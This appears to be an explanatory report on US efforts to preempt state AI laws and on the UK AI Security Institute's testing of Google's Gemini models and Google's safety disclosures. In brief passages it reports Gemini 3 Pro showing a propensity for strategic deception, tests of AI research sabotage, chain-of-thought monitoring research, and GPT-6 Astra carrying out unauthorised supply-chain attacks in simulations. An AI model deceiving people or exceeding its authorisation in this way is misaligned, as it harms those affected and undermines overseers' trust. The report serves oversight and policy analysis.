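Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so he relied on lawsuits and federal money. He told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The state could keep enforcing its law unless a judge agreed.

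The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider requiring states that receive grants either not to pass such laws or to promise not to enforce them while receiving the money. For a state that accepted, this would work like a temporary moratorium.

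Trump also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He asked two advisers to draft legislation for Congress, but said it should not preempt lawful state rules on child safety or on state governments' own use of AI. The order was broader than Google's request to preempt state laws that affect frontier models. Trump singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which concerns how businesses use AI.

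Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with one based on giving people notice, before any court ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. Lawsuits may influence a state even without a judgment, although Colorado had amended the law before.

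In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC argued that the FTC had no such power.

### Government access, and calls to slow down

In June 2026 the administration moved towards the federal testing Google had proposed. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, argued that the result was licensing in practice. Google had asked for voluntary evaluations but opposed checkpoints of this kind. Its "test once" proposal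 would still need other countries to accept the American results.

Google also kept working with state legislators. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempted some of their key products. Chatbot laws regulate a use of AI, so Google could help write them and still want the federal government to control the rules for frontier models.

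On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Demis Hassabis wrote on X that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

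In 2025 Google treated slower development as a reason to override state laws. Hassabis could support a deliberate slowdown for safety without contradicting Google's opposition to delays caused by inconsistent rules. But after his statement, Google can no longer assume that a law is bad because it slows development.

On 29 September leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier safety with Trump. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, contrasted such voluntary measures with events in Congress, where Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that regulation might take time.

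### Congress in 2026

Congress had still not passed a preemption statute by December 2026, but the proposals had changed. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For three years, it would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

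The draft therefore answered the main objection to the 2025 moratorium, though one safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also subject Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to audits twice a year, whereas Google had asked for voluntary evaluations.

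Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws and protect minors. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in force.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected that this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. If that standard were a floor, California could keep any stricter frontier rules, and Google would still not have the single set of rules it requested in 2025.

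## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro twelve days after proposing to the US government that a developer's home government should test the developer's models. A dispute followed in Britain over whether and when AISI had tested the model, and why Google would not say.

### What a developer can offer a government tester

A developer can offer AISI several different things, and can give one without the others:

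- Access before release, or pre-deployment testing, lets AISI find a weakness while the developer can still fix it or hold the model back.
- Access after release lets AISI report problems, but the public is already using the model.
- Deeper access gives AISI more than an ordinary customer gets, such as a version with the safety filters turned off or details of how the safeguards work.
- Public disclosure tells everyone else who tested the model, when, and what they found.

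AISI tests models "before and after deployment", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to pre-deployment testing, but three of them had not yet provided access by the following April, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

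### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to AISI (Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

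The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google released experimental versions in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card at the production launch. But TIME reported that Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

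Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune described it as six pages long and TIME as eight. The card did not mention outside testing, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, the activist group that later organised the parliamentarians' letter. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

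Sixty parliamentarians, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, signed the letter, which appeared on 29 August. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the government bodies and other outside testers of each model (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Another signatory, the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

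Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson said that AISI and other outside groups were among those who carried out "rigorous safety checks" on its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as private testers. But it said it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March.

Google described these checks as part of its "development process". That may be literally true, because Google was still releasing new preview versions in May. But AISI's tests came too late to affect the decision to release the model to the public in March.

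### Did Google break the Frontier AI Safety Commitments?

The summit where Google made these pledges took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, as the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms. TIME and Fortune both misdated it to February 2024. The charges against Google concern three of the eight numbered commitments, which AGORA reproduces.

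Under commitment I, Google promised to assess a model's risks at several stages, including before deployment, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". These could come from independent testers, its home government, or "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of this commitment because its first safety report came three weeks late and did not mention outside testing.

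This charge is weak because Google said it had tested the model itself before release, and a late report does not prove otherwise. Google also did not have to give AISI early access, since AISI is not part of its home government. However, the commitment has no exception for experimental releases, so Google still had to assess the risks before releasing a model it called experimental.

Commitment VII calls for "public transparency" about how a company carries out its other pledges. In the introduction to the commitments, Google also agreed to tell the public what its models can and cannot do and which uses are appropriate. Neither passage sets a deadline, and Google published detailed results within five weeks.

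Google can therefore argue that it kept to the wording of the pledge, but its delay defeated much of the pledge's purpose. People reading it would reasonably expect safety information by the time they could use the model, since a later report cannot help them decide whether to rely on the model in the meantime. A strict deadline might, however, lead staff to rush their tests.

Google's position is weakest on Commitment VIII, in which it promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" and academics help to assess its models' risks. Google could have met this commitment by saying that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Instead, it did not answer Fortune's question in April, and it mentioned "external testers" without naming them or saying whether any worked for a government.

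PauseAI called this an explicit violation. The commitment does not require a company to name its testers or to give a separate explanation for each model, but it specifically mentions governments, and Google did not publicly confirm AISI's role until five months after the release. On an ordinary reading, Google failed to keep this commitment during that time. Google was willing to tell TIME in August, so the information was probably not too sensitive to publish in April.

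Some of Google's rivals disclosed less. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because its AI laboratory was nearby, in London. The comparison suggests that Google was not unusually secretive for the industry, though it was still responsible for keeping its own promise. The comparison also supports Miller's argument that voluntary commitments were not working.

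### What outside testers found in Gemini 3 Pro

Google did better with its next major model. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and dated the model card the same day. A separate 25-page safety report, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), followed that month and described the outside tests by subject:

| Risk | What the outside testers found |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Possible time savings for trained users, but little or even negative benefit for less trained ones |
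| Radiological and nuclear weapons | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest of four levels |
| Cyberattacks | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks, but weaker on hard ones |
| Extremism and harm to democracy | Few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts |
| Sabotage of AI research | More able than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent at complex sabotage |
| Deception | A "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances" |

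The result on deception was the least favourable. Google's experts accepted that deception could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its surroundings.

Google wrote that the outside groups chose their own methods and that their findings contributed to its decision on whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. The groups tested a "similar earlier version" rather than the final model, and Google ran its own tests to check that the two did not differ materially in ability. Testing an earlier version is a reasonable way to give testers time before a launch, but it means relying on Google to judge whether later changes mattered.

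Google did not name the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro in its safety report on the model. In its launch post, however, it said it had given "early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode (Pichai, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). This is the clearest public evidence that AISI had a Gemini model before release. Google did not say how long AISI had the model, what level of access it had, or which findings, if any, were AISI's.

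### How Google's disclosure compared with other companies'

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risks, compared how companies used outside testers. The comparison covered Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than Gemini 3 Pro, and relied partly on the companies' own survey answers. A "helpful-only" model in this comparison is one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

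| Model | Outside testers named | Deepest access | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Nine, including AISI | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Early snapshot | Not given |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI's Grok 4 | None | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks |
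| Meta's Llama 4 | No outside testing mentioned | Not given | Not given |

Google gave its testers more time than OpenAI did but shallower access, and it disclosed less about who they were. The deepest access was to a preview dated 6 May, six weeks after Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. Google may have counted any testing before the finished version as "pre-deployment", which is the practice the parliamentarians wanted to end.

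The companies also differed in who reported the findings. METR, one of OpenAI's testers, published its own full report on GPT-5. Google's staff reviewed the outside testers' raw data, rated the severity of any harm and wrote the reports themselves, so readers could not compare Google's summary with the testers' own account.

AISI has described its work with Google's rivals in more detail. In September 2025, it wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that were not public.

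### The memorandum of December 2025

The British government published its memorandum with Google on 11 December 2025, less than four months after the letter. Science minister Liz Kendall signed for DSIT, and Demis Hassabis for Google. The memorandum is not legally binding, and its 36-month term should end in late 2028.

Much of the memorandum covers subjects other than testing. Google agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" service and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. It also plans to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain, according to Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government*.

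The section on security contains two promises that matter for AISI. The first is "priority technical access" to Google's frontier models. Neither the UK government nor Google defined the phrase. It could mean that AISI gets models earlier than others, gets deeper access, or simply gets a faster response when it asks.

The second is an exchange of technical information, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress". The government could use these to detect that AI systems were speeding up the development of better AI. Outsiders might otherwise learn of this late, because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it.

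The Gemini 3 Pro safety report suggests what such an indicator might be. Google had the model attempt five research tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that each take a person several hours. The model did better than Gemini 2.5 but scored well below the level at which Google would raise an alert. Google could share results like these with AISI while a model is still in internal use, but it did not specify in the memorandum which indicators it would share or how often.

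Google did not promise in the memorandum to:

- give AISI any model before release, or a minimum time to test it;
- delay or change a release because of what AISI finds;
- provide helpful-only models or details of its safeguards;
- let AISI publish its results, or tell the public which models it has tested.

The memorandum would not have prevented the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, because Google could give AISI "priority" access the day after a release and still honor the agreement.

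### The research agreement

Google DeepMind announced a research agreement with AISI on the same day. The agreement is almost certainly separate from the published memorandum, which covers DSIT's broader partnership with the company and does not set out the research areas that Isaac and Larter announced. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* calls the agreement a "research MOU" and describes it as part of that broader partnership. Neither AISI nor Google DeepMind included the agreement's text in its announcement, so the public knows the contents only from their summaries.

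Isaac and Larter named three areas of joint research:

- Researchers will develop ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", for signs of a problem.
- They will study how a model can harm people's wellbeing even when it follows instructions correctly.
- They will simulate real work tasks and have experts score them, to help predict AI's long-term effects on jobs.

AISI listed only the first and third among its "initial" areas. Isaac and Larter promised access to Google's "proprietary models, data and ideas", while AISI mentioned sharing only data and ideas.

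The agreement raised a question about AISI's independence, since it would test the models of a research partner. When Fortune asked about this, Isaac said that the agreement created "a separate kind of relationship", that no money would change hands, and that the researchers would publish their work, but he did not directly address AISI's objectivity (Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*).

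The lack of payment removes one source of pressure, but AISI still depends on Google's goodwill for access. The government could also become a larger customer for Gemini while testing it. However, AISI has published unfavourable results about companies it works with closely. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

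### What followed in 2026

In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access Google had given for Gemini 3. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He neither confirmed nor denied Google's account. The public therefore has to rely mostly on the companies to learn what AISI has tested.

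Google's own safety reporting soon fell short again. In November 2025 it had held back Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, to allow more time for safety tests. In February 2026 it released a much stronger Deep Think without accompanying safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said the improvement did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run additional tests and would share them.

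AISI published much more about other companies' models that year. Its blog carried evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese model Kimi K3. As of 26 October 2026, no post on the blog had Gemini in its title. AISI may still have tested Gemini models privately or included them in wider studies, such as one that ran seven unnamed models through simulated cyberattacks. Its trends report combined the results of many models and did not set out to compare developers.

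There is also little public evidence of work under the research agreement. None of the blog's titles or summaries up to that date mentions a joint publication with Google DeepMind. AISI did publish work on related subjects, including a study of AI and workplace productivity in February and a report on the oversight of AI systems in May. Ten months is a short time for research, and some joint work may have appeared elsewhere. The partnership with Microsoft that AISI announced in May explicitly included testing safeguards and testing for high-risk capabilities, which Google's research agreement does not appear to include.

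Google's most important release of the year, Gemini 4 Argon, went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google published a post on the model's safety on 13 October (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*), and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the latest version of the model's card. The post came almost two weeks late if deployment begins when the first outside customers get a model, but the limited release did not count as deployment if that begins with public access, as the parliamentarians proposed.

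Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing and on work with other third parties. AISI had not announced an evaluation of the model by late October, so it had not publicly confirmed whether it received Gemini 4 Argon before release.

In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, although it had previously given AISI models at several stages of development, along with internal security information (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Google could also withhold a future Gemini model from AISI.
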